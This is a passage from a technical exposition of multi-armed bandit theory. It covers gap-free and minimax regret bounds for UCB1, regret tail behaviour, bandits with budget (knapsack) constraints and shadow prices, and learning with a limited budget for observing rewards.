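As a gap approaches zero, 8 ln T/Δ grows without limit, although the actual loss disappears. A learner that plays an arm with a gap of 0.0001 in all 10,000 rounds loses a total of 1. Kaufmann and Garivier suggest that one may prefer a bound that doesn't involve the gaps for such problems. We can derive one from the UCB1 bound by treating small and large gaps separately.

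Choose any threshold g. The learner plays arms with gaps of at most g no more than T times in total, so they cost at most gT. For each arm with a larger gap, the logarithmic term is at most 8 ln T/g. There are fewer than K such arms, so

$$\text{Regret}(T)\ \le\ gT+\frac{8K\ln T}{g}+\Big(1+\frac{\pi^2}{3}\Big)K .$$

The first term rises with g and the second falls. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, at g = √(8K ln T/T), which gives

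$$\text{Regret}(T)\ \le\ 4\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{KT\ln T}+\Big(1+\frac{\pi^2}{3}\Big)K .$$

The threshold appears only in the proof, and the policy is still UCB1. The bound is worst for gaps near g. Smaller gaps add little regret even if the learner never detects them, and the learner detects larger ones sooner.

No policy can do much better than √(KT) on every problem. Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz (2016), in *Explore First, Exploit Next*, state the known result, called the minimax lower bound. For every policy, every T and every K ≥ 2, there is a problem with rewards between 0 and 1 on which

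$$\text{Regret}(T)\ \ge\ \tfrac{1}{20}\min\{\sqrt{KT},\,T\}.$$

To see why, suppose a learner tosses K fair coins. Over T tosses, at least one coin gets T/K tosses or fewer on average. Now raise that coin's chance of heads to ½ + ε, with ε = ¼√(K/T). Each toss of it provides about 2ε² of evidence of the change, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, so T/K tosses provide about 1/8. By Pinsker's inequality, this much evidence can raise the altered coin's expected share of the tosses by at most about a quarter. Its share is then at most about three quarters with two coins, and lower with more. The learner therefore tosses a fair coin at least about a quarter of the time and loses ε on each of those tosses, which adds up to about √(KT)/16.

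The hard problem in this argument changes with the horizon, because ε shrinks as T grows. The lower bound is therefore compatible with logarithmic regret on every fixed problem. UCB1's gap-free bound grows faster than the lower bound only by a factor of √(ln T), and Kaufmann and Garivier mention bounds without that factor. The constants differ by much more, so for two arms and 10,000 rounds, the lower bound is about 7 and UCB1's upper bound is about 2,440.

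### Calculating a bound before the first round

Unlike consistency, the gap-free bound gives a time, the same for all problems, by which the average loss per round falls below a chosen level. For two arms, UCB1's bound on the average loss falls to 0.05 per round at about 325,000 rounds. Halving the target to 0.025 raises this to about 1.45 million rounds, while keeping it at 0.05 but using twenty arms raises it to about 3.9 million. A designer can therefore see before starting how many more rounds an extra arm may require, and whether the planned number is enough for this guarantee.

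Often the designer cannot choose the horizon T. *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits* (Zhou, Li and Wang, 2026) gives the examples of a product launch and a clinical trial, whose lengths depend on outside constraints. The designer can then calculate the largest expected loss for the given T or look for a T-specific policy with a smaller one.

Nobody can evaluate the gap-dependent bound in this way, because it requires the gaps, and knowing them would leave little to learn. The smallest gaps contribute most to the sum and are also the hardest to estimate from a pilot study, since distinguishing a gap of Δ from zero takes on the order of 1/Δ² plays. If the pilot data are consistent with a gap of zero, the bound could be arbitrarily large.

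A website can still use the gap-dependent bound if it has good reason to think that its two headlines' click rates differ by at least five percentage points, because it can calculate the bound for that gap. The bound also shows which features make a problem easy. If the number of arms doubles and the new arms have similar gaps, the logarithmic part of the gap-dependent bound roughly doubles, while the gap-free bound rises by about 40 percent. Both bounds hold for the same policy, so its regret is at most the smaller of the two.

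Neither bound shows which policies perform better. Auer and colleagues tested a version of UCB1 whose confidence intervals also use the observed variance of the rewards. It did substantially better than UCB1 in essentially all of their simulations, which ran for 100,000 plays with two or ten arms, but they could not prove a regret bound for it.

### The early phase, when regret is linear

For short horizons, UCB1's bound is larger than any possible loss. Garivier and colleagues prove a lower bound for the beginning of this period, when regret has to grow about linearly. They consider policies that always give the best arm at least its equal share of the plays, T/K on average. Like the condition in the Lai–Robbins bound, this excludes a policy that always plays arm 1. Any policy that meets the condition must play every arm a often at first:

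$$\mathbb{E}[N_a(T)]\ \ge\ \frac{T}{K}\Big(1-\sqrt{2T\,d(r_a,r^*)}\Big),$$

where d is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The proof resembles the argument with the fair coins. Change arm a so that it becomes the best arm, and the policy must give it at least T/K plays. While T is small, the data can hardly distinguish this altered problem from the original one, so the policy must play a nearly as often in the original.

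Up to T = 1/(8d), each inferior arm therefore gets at least half of an equal share of the rounds, and regret grows at least linearly with T. This linear phase lasts at least 625 rounds for coins with chances of heads of 0.50 and 0.49, but the guarantee covers only six rounds for 0.6 and 0.5. In simulations of Thompson sampling, Garivier and colleagues found that the phase probably lasts longer than these minimums.

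The number of rounds this result covers does not depend on the number of arms, although a learner with more arms needs more rounds to try them all. A further theorem accounts for the number of arms by counting the plays of all inferior arms together, under mild conditions of symmetry and monotonicity. For seven advertisements with click rates from 4.3 to 5 percent, the bound for the worst single advertisement guarantees it half of an equal share of showings for about 231 rounds. The joint bound applies for about 1,619 rounds, during which at least three sevenths of all showings go to inferior advertisements.

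These results hold for every problem, whereas the minimax bound holds only for a specially chosen one. Garivier and colleagues conclude that regret has three phases. At first the learner plays all arms about equally, then it has enough data to begin to see differences between them, and finally it only confirms what it has already found. Regret grows logarithmically only in the final phase, which they say may often be out of reach in applications.

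They also prove a lower bound for the logarithmic phase that holds at finite horizons and names all its terms, but its constants make it uninformative for any realistic number of rounds. It equals the Lai–Robbins expression reduced by several corrections, one of which is at least ln((ln T)⁹)/ln T for any policy with the usual constants. After the first few rounds, this correction stays above 1 until T reaches about 25 trillion, so the bound is negative over that range. A different choice in the proof would lower that threshold.

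### Bad runs

Expected regret is an average over all possible runs. Let R be the loss in a single run, measured as the number of plays of each inferior arm times its gap, summed over the inferior arms. By Markov's inequality, the probability that R is at least x is at most the expected regret divided by x. If the expected regret is 50 over 10,000 rounds, one run in a hundred could still lose 5,000.

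A high-probability bound limits the loss in all but a small share δ of runs. It takes only a small change to the UCB1 argument. If the designer knows T and sets the width to √(ln(2KT/δ)/(2s)), then with probability at least 1 − δ no average is ever off by its width or more. In those runs, the learner stops playing an inferior arm once its width is less than half the gap, so

$$R\ \le\ \sum_{a:\,\Delta_a>0}\Big(\frac{2\ln(2KT/\delta)}{\Delta_a}+\Delta_a\Big).$$

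Reducing δ from one in a hundred to one in a million adds only about 18/Δ_a to the bound for each inferior arm. However, the inequality does not cover the remaining runs, in which the loss may be linear in T. A tail bound is stronger because it limits the probability of a loss above x for every x.

Policies tuned for the lowest expected regret turn out to have poor tails. Fan and Glynn (2021), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, study policies that reach the Lai–Robbins constant. For many families of continuous rewards, including normal rewards with known variance, they prove that

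$$P(R>x)\approx\frac1x$$

for all x from any small power of T up to a fixed fraction of T. The symbol ≈ means that the logarithms of the two sides have a ratio that tends to 1. Expected regret of order ln T already requires the probability to fall about this fast, so these policies have nearly the heaviest tail they could have. The theorem concerns large T, but simulations by Fan and Glynn indicate that it is accurate at fairly short horizons too.

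The cause is bad luck with the best arm early on. Suppose its first rewards are so low that it appears to have an expected reward z, below the second-best arm's r₂. A tuned policy then plays it only about ln T/d(z, r₂) times, which is just enough to rule it out. The true rewards look this bad for that long with a probability of roughly

$$\exp\Big(-\ln T\,\frac{d(z,r^*)}{d(z,r_2)}\Big)=T^{-d(z,r^*)/d(z,r_2)}.$$

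For normal rewards, the ratio in the exponent approaches 1 as z falls, which gives a probability of about 1/T. Overrating an inferior arm does far less harm, because the learner keeps playing it and soon discovers the mistake. To stay misled for a number of rounds proportional to T, the learner would need a run of lucky rewards of similar length, and the probability of such a run falls exponentially in T. By contrast, an underrated best arm gets few plays, so the learner collects little evidence to correct the error.

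With rewards of 0 or 1, the tail of the regret distribution is somewhat lighter. For two coins that land heads with probability 0.6 and 0.5, the exponent is ln 0.4/ln 0.5, or 1.32. At 10,000 rounds, the formula corresponds to about 13 tails in a row from the better coin, which happens about five times in a million. As the two probabilities get closer, the exponent approaches 1 again. *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards* (Panda and Agrawal, 2026) extends the analysis to policies that assume only that rewards lie in a known range or have a bounded moment. For rewards with finitely many possible values, its upper bound on the tail exactly matches Fan and Glynn's lower bound.

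A loss proportional to T that occurs with probability 1/T adds only a constant to expected regret, but it dominates measures that give more weight to large losses. Where the 1/x law holds, Fan and Glynn show that the expected square of regret grows at least roughly as fast as T. The standard deviation is then at least of order √T, while the mean is of order ln T. *Toward the Optimal Regret-Instability Trade-off in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) points out that even policies with similar regret may differ in how predictably they divide the plays among the arms.

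Small errors in the assumptions can also make runs with very high regret common enough to affect the mean. One example is the version of KL-UCB for normal rewards, which ranks arms by their highest plausible expected reward. If the true variance is twice the assumed one, Fan and Glynn's formula gives a probability of about 1/√x that regret exceeds x, and expected regret grows at least roughly like √T. If the variance is correct but an arm's successive rewards have a correlation of 0.5, expected regret grows at least roughly like T^(2/3).

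Fan and Glynn propose exploring more. Multiplying the squared width of the confidence intervals by 1 + b changes the tail from 1/x to x^(−(1+b)) or lighter, but requires about 1 + b times as much exploration. UCB1's squared width is already four times that of the corresponding tuned policy for rewards between 0 and 1, so by their result its tail falls at least about as fast as x⁻⁴. The large constant in UCB1's bound therefore comes with some protection against bad runs.

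Much lighter tails are possible if the designer gives up logarithmic regret. *A Simple and Optimal Policy Design with Safety against Heavy-Tailed Risk* (Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu, 2022) showed that policies with only logarithmic regret on every fixed problem always have heavy tails, whereas policies with worst-case regret of order √T can have light ones. The high-probability bound above suggests why. If the failure probability δ were e^(−√T), ln(1/δ) would equal √T, so the bound on regret would grow like √T/Δ even on easy problems. Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu build on the 2022 paper in *Regret Distribution in Stochastic Bandits* (2023).

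The 2023 paper derives the full trade-off. Its policy plays all remaining arms in turn and eliminates any arm whose confidence interval lies entirely below another's. The intervals start much wider than usual and later shrink faster. In the version that matches UCB1's gap-free bound of order √(KT ln T), the probability that regret exceeds x falls roughly like e^(−x/√T) once x is well above √T. On an easy problem, however, the guarantee on expected regret is of order √T ln T rather than ln T.

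With two arms, 10,000 rounds and the policy's tuning constants set to 1, the extra caution means that the learner has to play each arm about 430 times before it can eliminate either. In return, Simchi-Levi and colleagues' explicit tail bound guarantees that the probability of losing 5,000 or more is below one in a million, whatever the expected rewards are. The bound gives no information about losses below about 2,400.

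Knowing the horizon T also helps on a fixed problem. If expected regret is allowed to grow like T^β, with 0 < β < 1, a policy that knows T can reduce the probability of a large loss to about e^(−T^β). A policy that doesn't know T can at best reduce the probability of a loss above x to about e^(−x^β), which is larger when x is much smaller than T. Without knowing T, the policy cannot match its early exploration to the full horizon, and a loss of x can build up in a number of rounds proportional to x. The advantage of knowing T disappears when the probability is measured on the worst problem for each horizon.

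## How a spending budget enters the bound

The UCB1 bound covers a learner whose only limit is the number of rounds. When plays also cost money, most methods set a price per unit of budget, multiply each arm's cost by that price, and subtract the result from the arm's estimated reward. They then choose among the arms almost as if there were no budget. The learner has to find the right price while it plays, which adds to its regret.

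### The shadow price

In the running example, arm A earns 0.8 at a cost of 1, arm B earns 0.4 at a cost of 0.1, and the budget is 2,500 for 10,000 rounds. One more unit of budget would let the learner replace B with A in 1/0.9 more rounds, each of which adds 0.4, so the shadow price is λ = 0.4/0.9, or about 0.444. If we charge each arm for its cost at this price, the two arms are worth the same:

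$$0.8-0.444\times 1=0.356,\qquad 0.4-0.444\times 0.1=0.356.$$

At any lower price, A looks better in every round, and a learner that follows the price runs out of money. At any higher price, B looks better, and the learner has money left over.

The shadow price depends on the budget. With a budget of 1,000 or less, an extra unit buys ten more plays of B, so the price is 4. Between 1,000 and 10,000, the price is 0.444. At 10,000 or more, extra money is useless, so the price is zero.

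Knowing the price isn't quite enough, because A and B tie at 0.444 and the learner still has to play A in the right share of rounds. A price that moves with spending takes care of this. Chzhen, Giraud and colleagues (2023), in *Small Total-Cost Constraints in Contextual Bandits with Knapsacks, with Application to Fairness*, give a rule of this kind. Let ρ = B/T be the allowance per round, which is 0.25 here. The price starts at zero, and each round goes as follows:

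1. The learner observes the context and computes two optimistic estimates for each arm, an upper confidence limit for its expected reward and a lower confidence limit for its expected cost.
2. It plays the arm with the highest estimated reward minus priced cost.
3. It adds γ times the difference between that arm's estimated cost and the allowance to the price. The price rises after overspending and falls after underspending, but never below zero.
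4. It updates its estimates with the reward and cost it observed.

Suppose the step size γ is 0.01 and the learner already knows the rewards and costs. It plays A for the first 60 rounds, raising the price by 0.0075 each time, until the price passes 0.444. Each play of B then lowers the price by 0.0015, so five plays of B undo one play of A. The learner soon settles into a cycle of one A and five Bs, which is the best mixture, without solving the linear program.

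The first 60 rounds cost 45 units more than the allowance. If the learner doesn't correct for this, its money runs out about 180 rounds early and it loses about 64 in reward. With γ = 0.001, the price takes ten times as long to rise and the loss is about 630. A very large γ also reduces the reward. With γ = 20, a single play of A raises the price to 15, which is so high that even B isn't worth its cost. The learner then skips three rounds before playing A again, and earns 2,000 instead of 4,667.

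### Three sources of loss

We can split the regret of any such method into three parts. The priced reward of arm a at price λ is r_a − λ(c_a − ρ), its expected reward minus λ times its spending above the allowance ρ. Let OPT be the value of the fluid benchmark.

1. At any price, the best arm's priced reward is at least OPT/T. The benchmark's mixture earns OPT/T per round and spends no more than the allowance on average, so its average priced reward is at least OPT/T. At least one arm does as well as this average.
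2. Suppose the price in round t is λ_t and the learner plays an arm whose priced reward is s_t below the best. The arm's expected reward is then at least OPT/T − s_t + λ_t(c_t − ρ), where c_t is its expected cost.
3. If the money runs out in round τ, the learner loses OPT/T in each remaining round.

Adding up the rounds gives, apart from a rounding term of at most about one round's reward,

$$\text{Regret}\ \le\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\underbrace{\sum_{t\le\tau}s_t}_{\text{choosing arms}}+\underbrace{\sum_{t\le\tau}\lambda_t(\rho-c_t)}_{\text{learning the price}}+\underbrace{(T-\tau)\frac{\text{OPT}}{T}}_{\text{running out early}}\Big].$$

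The first part contains the errors in the estimated rewards and costs. The second part is large if the price was high when the learner underspent and low when it overspent.

A good pricing rule controls the last two parts together. If the money runs out in round τ, the learner has spent ρ(T − τ) more than its allowance up to that point. At a constant price of OPT/B, the charge for this overspending would have been (T − τ)OPT/T, which equals the reward lost at the end. So it suffices for the pricing rule to collect nearly as much in charges as the best constant price between 0 and OPT/B would have.

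Immorlica, Sankararaman, Schapire and Slivkins build an algorithm on this idea in *Adversarial Bandits with Knapsacks*. They set up a game in which one learning algorithm chooses arms to maximize the priced reward and another chooses which resource to charge for, so as to minimize it. Any two standard algorithms with suitable guarantees will do. The regret is then at most of order

$$\frac{T}{B}\big(\text{arm player's regret}+\text{price player's regret}+\sqrt{T\ln T}\big),$$

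where the last term covers the randomness of rewards and costs. With standard choices, this is about (T/B)√(KT), ignoring logarithms. For the running example, counting the null arm as a third arm, this comes to about 690. The factor T/B is there because the algorithm has to allow for prices that high.

### The worst-case bound

Badanidiyuru and colleagues had already proved a bound with a better dependence on the budget. One of their two algorithms prices time as well as money and plays the arm with the highest ratio of estimated reward to priced cost. At the right prices, 0.444 per unit of money and 0.356 per round, this ratio is 1 for both A and B. Ignoring constants and logarithms, its regret is at most

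$$\sqrt{K\cdot\text{OPT}}+\text{OPT}\sqrt{\frac{K}{B}}.$$

The first term comes from errors in the estimated rewards, and the second from errors in the estimated costs. The cost errors add up to about √(KB) units of budget by the time the budget runs out. Each unit yields a reward of OPT/B on average, so these errors reduce the total reward by about OPT√(K/B). Learning the prices adds a term of order OPT√(ln d/B), where d is the number of resources. This term is no larger than the second, up to logarithmic factors.

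The table gives the value of the bound for the running example and for the same arms with a budget of only 100, in which case the best plan is to play B a thousand times.

| | Budget 2,500 | Budget 100 |
|---|---|---|
| OPT | 4,667 | 400 |
| √(K·OPT) | 118 | 35 |
| OPT√(K/B) | 162 | 69 |
| Sum | 280 | 104 |
| Sum as a share of OPT | 6% | 26% |
| Bound with logarithms, unknown constant set to 1 | 1,155 | 601 |

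The last row includes the logarithmic factors in Badanidiyuru and colleagues' theorem, which also contains an unspecified constant. Even if that constant is 1, the bound for the smaller budget is 601, while a learner that earns nothing loses only 400.

A longer horizon doesn't reduce the bound as a share of OPT, which is √(K/OPT) + √(K/B) and doesn't contain T. With a budget of 100, OPT stays at 400 however many rounds there are, so the share stays at 26 percent. Reducing it to 5 percent with these arms would require a budget of about 2,700. A bound of √(KT) is sublinear in T, but it is uninformative here once T passes about 53,000, because it then exceeds the benchmark's total reward of 400.

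Up to logarithms, no algorithm can improve on this bound in the worst case. Badanidiyuru and colleagues show this for the second term with a problem in which every arm always gives a reward of 1 and each play uses either one unit of budget or none. One arm uses a unit slightly less often than the others, which do so with probability p. The budget lasts for about B/p plays, or B/(pK) per arm, so the learner can't reliably detect a relative difference in budget use much smaller than √(K/B). If it fails to find the arm that uses less, it loses about that share of OPT, which is 17 percent with three arms and a budget of 100.

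### The average and the marginal value of money

Bounds for problems with contexts often have the form (OPT/B)√T. The ratio OPT/B is the average reward per unit of budget, whereas the shadow price is the extra reward from one more unit. In the running example, OPT/B is 1.87 and the shadow price is 0.44. The average is never smaller than the shadow price, and it can be much larger when the budget hardly matters. With a budget of 10,000, the learner can play A in every round, so the shadow price is zero, but OPT/B is still 0.8.

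Chzhen and colleagues replace the average, OPT/B, with the shadow price, λ, and prove a regret bound of order (1 + λ)√T, up to logarithms. The earlier argument needed the average because the price had to rise that high to make up for running out of money early. Chzhen and colleagues' learner aims to spend slightly less than its allowance, so with high probability the money lasts to the end and the price only has to reach λ. When money is the only scarce resource, the average and the shadow price are equal (both are 4 with a budget of 100), so the bound does not improve.

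The new bound is especially useful when the learner has a decent free option. Suppose a court can send people a free reminder of their hearing or pay for a ride, which costs at least 0.5. A unit of budget buys at most two rides, each of which adds at most 1 to the reward, so the shadow price is at most 2 however small the budget is. But OPT/B grows without limit as the budget shrinks, because the free reminders still produce rewards.

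Chzhen and colleagues argue that λ√T is the right target. If costs are random, total spending varies by about √T around its expected value, so a learner that must stay within the budget has to aim about √T below it. Each unit of budget it gives up reduces its reward by λ. They present this as a proof scheme rather than a full proof, and the argument doesn't cover problems with a null arm, where much slower growth may be possible.

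### How small the budget can be

Most guarantees for contextual problems assume that the budget is proportional to T. According to Chzhen and colleagues, two earlier methods work with budgets as small as about T^(3/4), after preliminary exploration to find the range of the price. A third works with budgets as small as about √T, but only for a finite set of contexts. Their method also works down to about √T, including for continuous contexts. When T is 10,000, T^(3/4) is 1,000 and √T is 100.

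The exponent 3/4 comes from choosing the step size γ without regard to the shadow price λ. As in the running example, the learner's price starts at zero, and the learner overspends by about λ/γ while the price climbs to λ. With γ = 1/√T, the overspend is about λ√T. If the learner knows only that λ is at most T/B, it has to reserve (T/B)√T of the budget in advance. This reserve must be smaller than B, so B must be larger than T^(3/4).

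Chzhen and colleagues avoid the problem by adjusting the step size γ during play. Their learner starts with γ = 1/√T, and whenever its overspending passes a threshold of order √T, it doubles γ and restarts. The number of restarts grows only with the logarithm of the shadow price, so total overspending stays near √T even when the shadow price is high. In a simulation about allocating transport assistance, the learner doubled γ twice and then kept it fixed.

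Fairness constraints are the reason for considering small budgets. Suppose a city gives transport vouchers to 10,000 people in two equal groups, and each group should receive about the same number. If a fair coin decides who gets a voucher, the totals typically differ by about 50. A limit on this difference acts like a budget, and it must be at least of order √T because even a fair lottery would exceed a tighter limit. The budget for the vouchers themselves can still be proportional to T.

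The constants behind "of order √T" are large here, as Chzhen and colleagues acknowledge. For a single budget, 10,000 rounds and 95 percent confidence, the smallest budget their theorem allows is at least 650,000, although total costs can't exceed 10,000. The theorem covers no budget smaller than the number of rounds, T, until T reaches about 300 million.

The simpler problem with a null arm and no negative costs does not need a budget of order √T, because the learner can stop spending at any time and the random variation in its costs is of order √B rather than √T. Badanidiyuru and colleagues' bound therefore needs only a budget that is large compared with the number of arms and some logarithms.

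### Stopping and overspending

If the learner must stop when its budget runs out, overspending reduces its total reward. If it may continue to round T, Slivkins and colleagues prove that regret and overspending are both of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, when the budget is proportional to T and some policy satisfies all the constraints with slack. Without the second condition, their bound is of order T^(3/4).

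We can compare such a result with one for a hard stop by reserving budget equal to the permitted overspending at the start and valuing it at the shadow price. In the running example, a reserve of 100 reduces the reward by about 44, or 1 percent of OPT. If the budget were 100, the same reserve would take up all of it. The lower bounds for small budgets also depend on the stopping rule, and Slivkins and colleagues note that they don't directly apply to a learner that can continue after the budget runs out.

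The way overspending is measured also matters. *Constrained Online Learning with Noisy Constraint Values* (Aggarwal, 2026) compares three measures. Terminal violation is the overspending left at the end, after early savings have offset later excesses. Budget violation is the largest total overspending over any run of consecutive rounds. It equals the size of the reserve the learner needs if the reserve starts full and savings can refill it but never overfill it, as with a battery. Hard violation adds up the overspending in every round without subtracting savings. If a learner alternately saves one unit and overspends by one over T rounds, the three measures are 0, 1 and T/2.

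Aggarwal studies a learner that chooses from a continuous range of actions, such as how much power to draw, and observes only noisy measurements of its consumption. The paper's algorithm has expected regret of order √T and expected budget violation of order √(T ln T). The extra logarithm can't be removed without increasing the order of regret. With normally distributed noise, any algorithm with worst-case regret of order √T has worst-case violation of at least order √(T ln T), and keeping the violation to order √T forces linear regret. At 10,000 rounds, the logarithm makes the violation bound about three times as large, ignoring constants.

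Noise has a much worse effect on hard violation. Suppose the reward equals the amount drawn, between 0 and 1, and the meter shows the draw minus ½, plus or minus 0.3 at random. The readings are the same whether the limit is always ½ and the meter is inaccurate, or the meter is exact and the limit jumps between 0.2 and 0.8. A learner that stays well below ½ loses reward in the first case, and one that draws ½ exceeds the limit in half the rounds in the second. Aggarwal proves that either the regret in the first case or the hard violation in the second is at least 0.1 × T, or 1,000 over 10,000 rounds. Even if the learner knows that the noise is normally distributed and how large it is, the larger of the two grows almost linearly.

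### Spending now or saving for later

These regret bounds for stochastic knapsack problems require the distributions of rewards and costs to stay fixed. Liu and colleagues showed this with an example of an arm whose reward changes halfway through. In the adversarial version, rewards and costs may follow any sequence, and the usual benchmark is the best fixed mixture of arms in hindsight. Immorlica and colleagues give a simple case in which the learner always loses a fixed share of this benchmark.

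As in Liu and colleagues' example, the budget is T/2 and the only real arm costs 1 per play. Here the arm's reward is ½ in every round of the first half, and either 1 throughout the second half or 0 throughout it. Take T = 10,000. If the reward falls to 0, the best fixed mixture plays the arm until the budget runs out and earns 2,500. If the reward rises to 1, the best fixed mixture plays the arm in half of all rounds and earns 3,750. The learner's best compromise is to play the arm 4,000 times in the first half. It then earns a total of 2,000 if the reward falls and 3,000 if it rises, which is 80 percent of the benchmark in both cases.

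Since regret can't be sublinear, Immorlica and colleagues bound the competitive ratio, the benchmark's reward divided by the learner's. In this example no learner can guarantee a ratio below 5/4. They get a stronger result by dividing the horizon into T/B phases of B rounds each. The reward rises by the same amount each phase, then drops to zero after a phase the learner can't predict. The learner has to keep some of its budget for every later phase in case the reward is still rising. With a hundred phases, it does best by spending about a third of its budget in the first phase, 8 percent in the second, 5 percent in the third and so on. It then earns about a third of the benchmark's reward, whenever the rewards stop. The ratio grows like ½ ln(T/B) as the number of phases increases.

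Their algorithm comes close to this limit, with a ratio of order ln T. It uses the pricing game from the stochastic problem, but requires a rough estimate of OPT/B. As Slivkins explains, the algorithm picks this estimate at random, and the ratio is constant when the estimate is close. The logarithm arises because there are about ln T scales to pick from.

*Best of Many Worlds Guarantees for Online Learning with Knapsacks* (2022) shows that a constant competitive ratio is possible without relying on luck when the budget is proportional to T. In *Online Learning under Budget and ROI Constraints via Weak Adaptivity*, Castiglioni, Celli and Kroer (2024) prove that a single pricing method has regret of about √T if conditions are fixed, and otherwise earns at least a share α/(1 + α) of the benchmark, apart from a sublinear loss. If the budget is the only constraint, α is B/T. The guaranteed share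 is therefore one fifth for the running example's budget of a quarter of the horizon, and one third for a budget of half the horizon, where Immorlica and colleagues' example would still permit 80 percent. A competitive ratio does not guarantee that the lost share will shrink over a longer horizon, as a sublinear regret bound does, but it holds even if the past does not help predict the future.

Other benchmarks change the ratio considerably. If the benchmark is a policy that can switch arms in any round and is chosen with full knowledge of the sequence, the ratio can be as high as T/B² for budgets below √T. With a budget of 10 and 10,000 rounds, that is 100. If the benchmark is the best single arm, the ratio can be of order K, which a learner achieves by picking an arm at random and playing it throughout.

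Sublinear regret becomes possible again if the benchmark cannot save budget for later rounds either. Aggarwal's guarantee holds for conditions that change arbitrarily because its benchmark is a fixed action that satisfies the constraint in every round. Slivkins and colleagues also use a weaker benchmark to get sublinear regret when conditions switch a limited number of times. In the example with the uncertain second half, a benchmark limited to its allowance in each round would play the arm half the time throughout. It would collect a total reward of 1,250 if the arm stops giving rewards and 3,750 if the reward rises, and a learner could match it in both cases by doing the same.

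## When the budget limits how often rewards are observed

A messaging service must decide at once whether to show a message, but it learns whether it was right only if it pays someone to review the case. *Bandits with Costly Reward Observations* (Tucker, Biddulph and colleagues, 2023) gives content moderation as an example of a problem in which acting is free but observing the reward costs money. Here the budget B is a feedback budget, the maximum number of rewards, or labels, that the learner may observe. A learner that has used up its labels can keep acting on what it knows, whereas the process ends when a spending budget runs out.

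### Why the number of labels matters more than the number of rounds

An average of n observed rewards has a standard error proportional to 1/√n. If a learner divides a budget of B observations equally among K arms, its estimate of each arm's mean reward is off by about √(K/B). It may therefore settle on an arm that is worse than the best one by about this much, which gives a regret of about T√(K/B) over T rounds.

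When B = T, the bound is the familiar √(KT). For two arms and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 141 if the learner sees every reward, 447 if it sees 1,000 and 1,414 if it sees 100. If B stays fixed as T grows, regret is linear. Regret is sublinear only if B grows too. With B = √T, for example, regret grows like T^(3/4).

Efroni, Merlis and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence-Budget Matching for Sequential Budgeted Learning*, prove that no learner can avoid this dependence on B. For any learner that uses at most B labels on average, there is a problem on which

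$$\text{Regret}(T)\ \ge\ \tfrac{1}{140}\min\{T\sqrt{K/B},\,T\}.$$

The earlier argument with fair coins explains why, once the altered coin's advantage is changed from ¼√(K/T) to ¼√(K/B). Only labelled tosses provide evidence of the change, but every toss of a fair coin adds to the loss, whether or not the learner sees the result. The total loss is about T√(K/B)/16, or 88 with two coins, 100 labels and 10,000 rounds.

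### Paying for each label

Tucker and colleagues replace the limit on labels with a price c for each one, which they subtract from the reward. Suppose a standard learner has regret of at most k√n after n labelled rounds, and its average loss per round gets no worse once it stops buying labels. Its total loss is then at most

$$cn+\frac{kT}{\sqrt n},$$

which is smallest at n = (kT/2c)^(2/3). If c and k are both 1, a learner with 10,000 rounds should buy about 292 labels, and its total loss is at most about 877. With a million rounds it should buy about 6,300, which is less than 1 percent of the rewards. Total loss grows like T^(2/3) instead of √T, and Tucker and colleagues prove a lower bound with the same growth.

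Labels can cost more for some arms than for others. *The Price of Knowledge* (Schur, Lago and Fiez, 2026) gives the example of AI-written answers, where a person can check a short factual reply cheaply but a legal argument may need an expert. The paper proves that without contexts, a learner does no worse by buying all its labels first and then playing a single arm to the end. Unlabelled rounds provide no information, so the learner can move the labelled rounds to the front without changing what it learns. It can then pick one arm at random from those it would have played in the unlabelled rounds and play it for the rest, with the same expected loss.

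Setting a limit on observations is easier than setting a price for them when the harm they cause isn't financial. Efroni and colleagues mention recommendation systems that annoy users by asking for ratings, and argue that there is often no clear way to express this annoyance in units of reward. Other versions of the problem change what information the learner can get. In *Best-of-Both Worlds for linear contextual bandits with paid observations* (2025), the learner can pay to see the results of arms it did not play. In *Multi-Armed Bandits With Best-Action Queries* (2026), it can use a limited number of queries to find out which arm to play in a particular round.

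### Confidence-Budget Matching

Requesting labels as early as possible can fail when contexts matter and the budget arrives gradually. Suppose half of all messages arrive by day and half at night, and the moderation service's budget allows one more review with each daytime message. A learner that uses every label immediately reviews only daytime messages and learns nothing about those sent at night. Efroni and colleagues construct a problem of this kind in which such a learner has regret of at least T/4, although the budget covers half of all rounds on average. They also show that using labels immediately works well if contexts are random and nobody adjusts the budget in response to the contexts or the learner's choices.

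Their alternative, Confidence-Budget Matching, saves labels for choices about which the learner is still uncertain. Let B(t) be the total number of labels allowed up to round t, including those already used. The learner picks an arm as in UCB1, and asks for a label only if the arm's confidence interval is wider than about √(K/B(t)). In the basic problem without contexts, the regret bound follows in four steps (constants and logarithms omitted):

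1. The interval of an arm with n labels has a width of about 1/√n. The learner therefore asks only if the arm has fewer than about B(t)/K labels, and with K arms it never exceeds the budget.
2. As in the UCB1 proof, choosing the arm with the highest upper limit keeps the loss in any round to at most the width of that arm's interval, as long as the intervals contain the true expected rewards.
3. In labelled rounds, the intervals shrink as they do for an ordinary learner, so these rounds cost at most about √(KT) in total.
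4. In unlabelled rounds, the interval is already narrower than the threshold, so each of them costs at most about √(K/B(t)).

If all B labels are available from the start, the two parts add up to

$$\sqrt{KT}+T\sqrt{\frac KB}=\sqrt{KT}\,\Big(1+\sqrt{\frac TB}\Big).$$

The second part is larger if the labels arrive late. With 1,000 labels over 10,000 rounds, it is twice as large if the learner gets one label every ten rounds as it is if all of them are available at the start. If they all arrive at the very end, regret is linear in the number of rounds. Knowing when future labels will arrive helps little in the worst case, because Confidence-Budget Matching matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors without this information.

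The constants in Efroni and colleagues' theorem are too large to be useful for two arms and 1,000 labels. With the theorem's threshold and a fixed budget B, the learner stops labelling each of the K arms after about B/(16K) labels, so it leaves about fifteen sixteenths of its budget unused. In this example, the threshold exceeds 1 after the first hundred rounds, so step 4 allows a loss of more than 1 per round, although rewards lie between 0 and 1.

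### When a cheap surrogate is always visible

Sometimes the learner sees an easily measured substitute for the reward in every round. For example, a health app that prompts people to exercise can record their activity automatically, while assessing their health takes more effort. *The Surrogate Is Not the Reward* (Lee and Kosorok, 2026) calls the recorded activity a surrogate and the health assessment the primary outcome. In each round, the learner sees the context, acts, sees the surrogate and then decides whether to use some of its budget to observe the primary outcome. Regret depends only on the primary outcome, so a learner that maximized activity could still have high regret.

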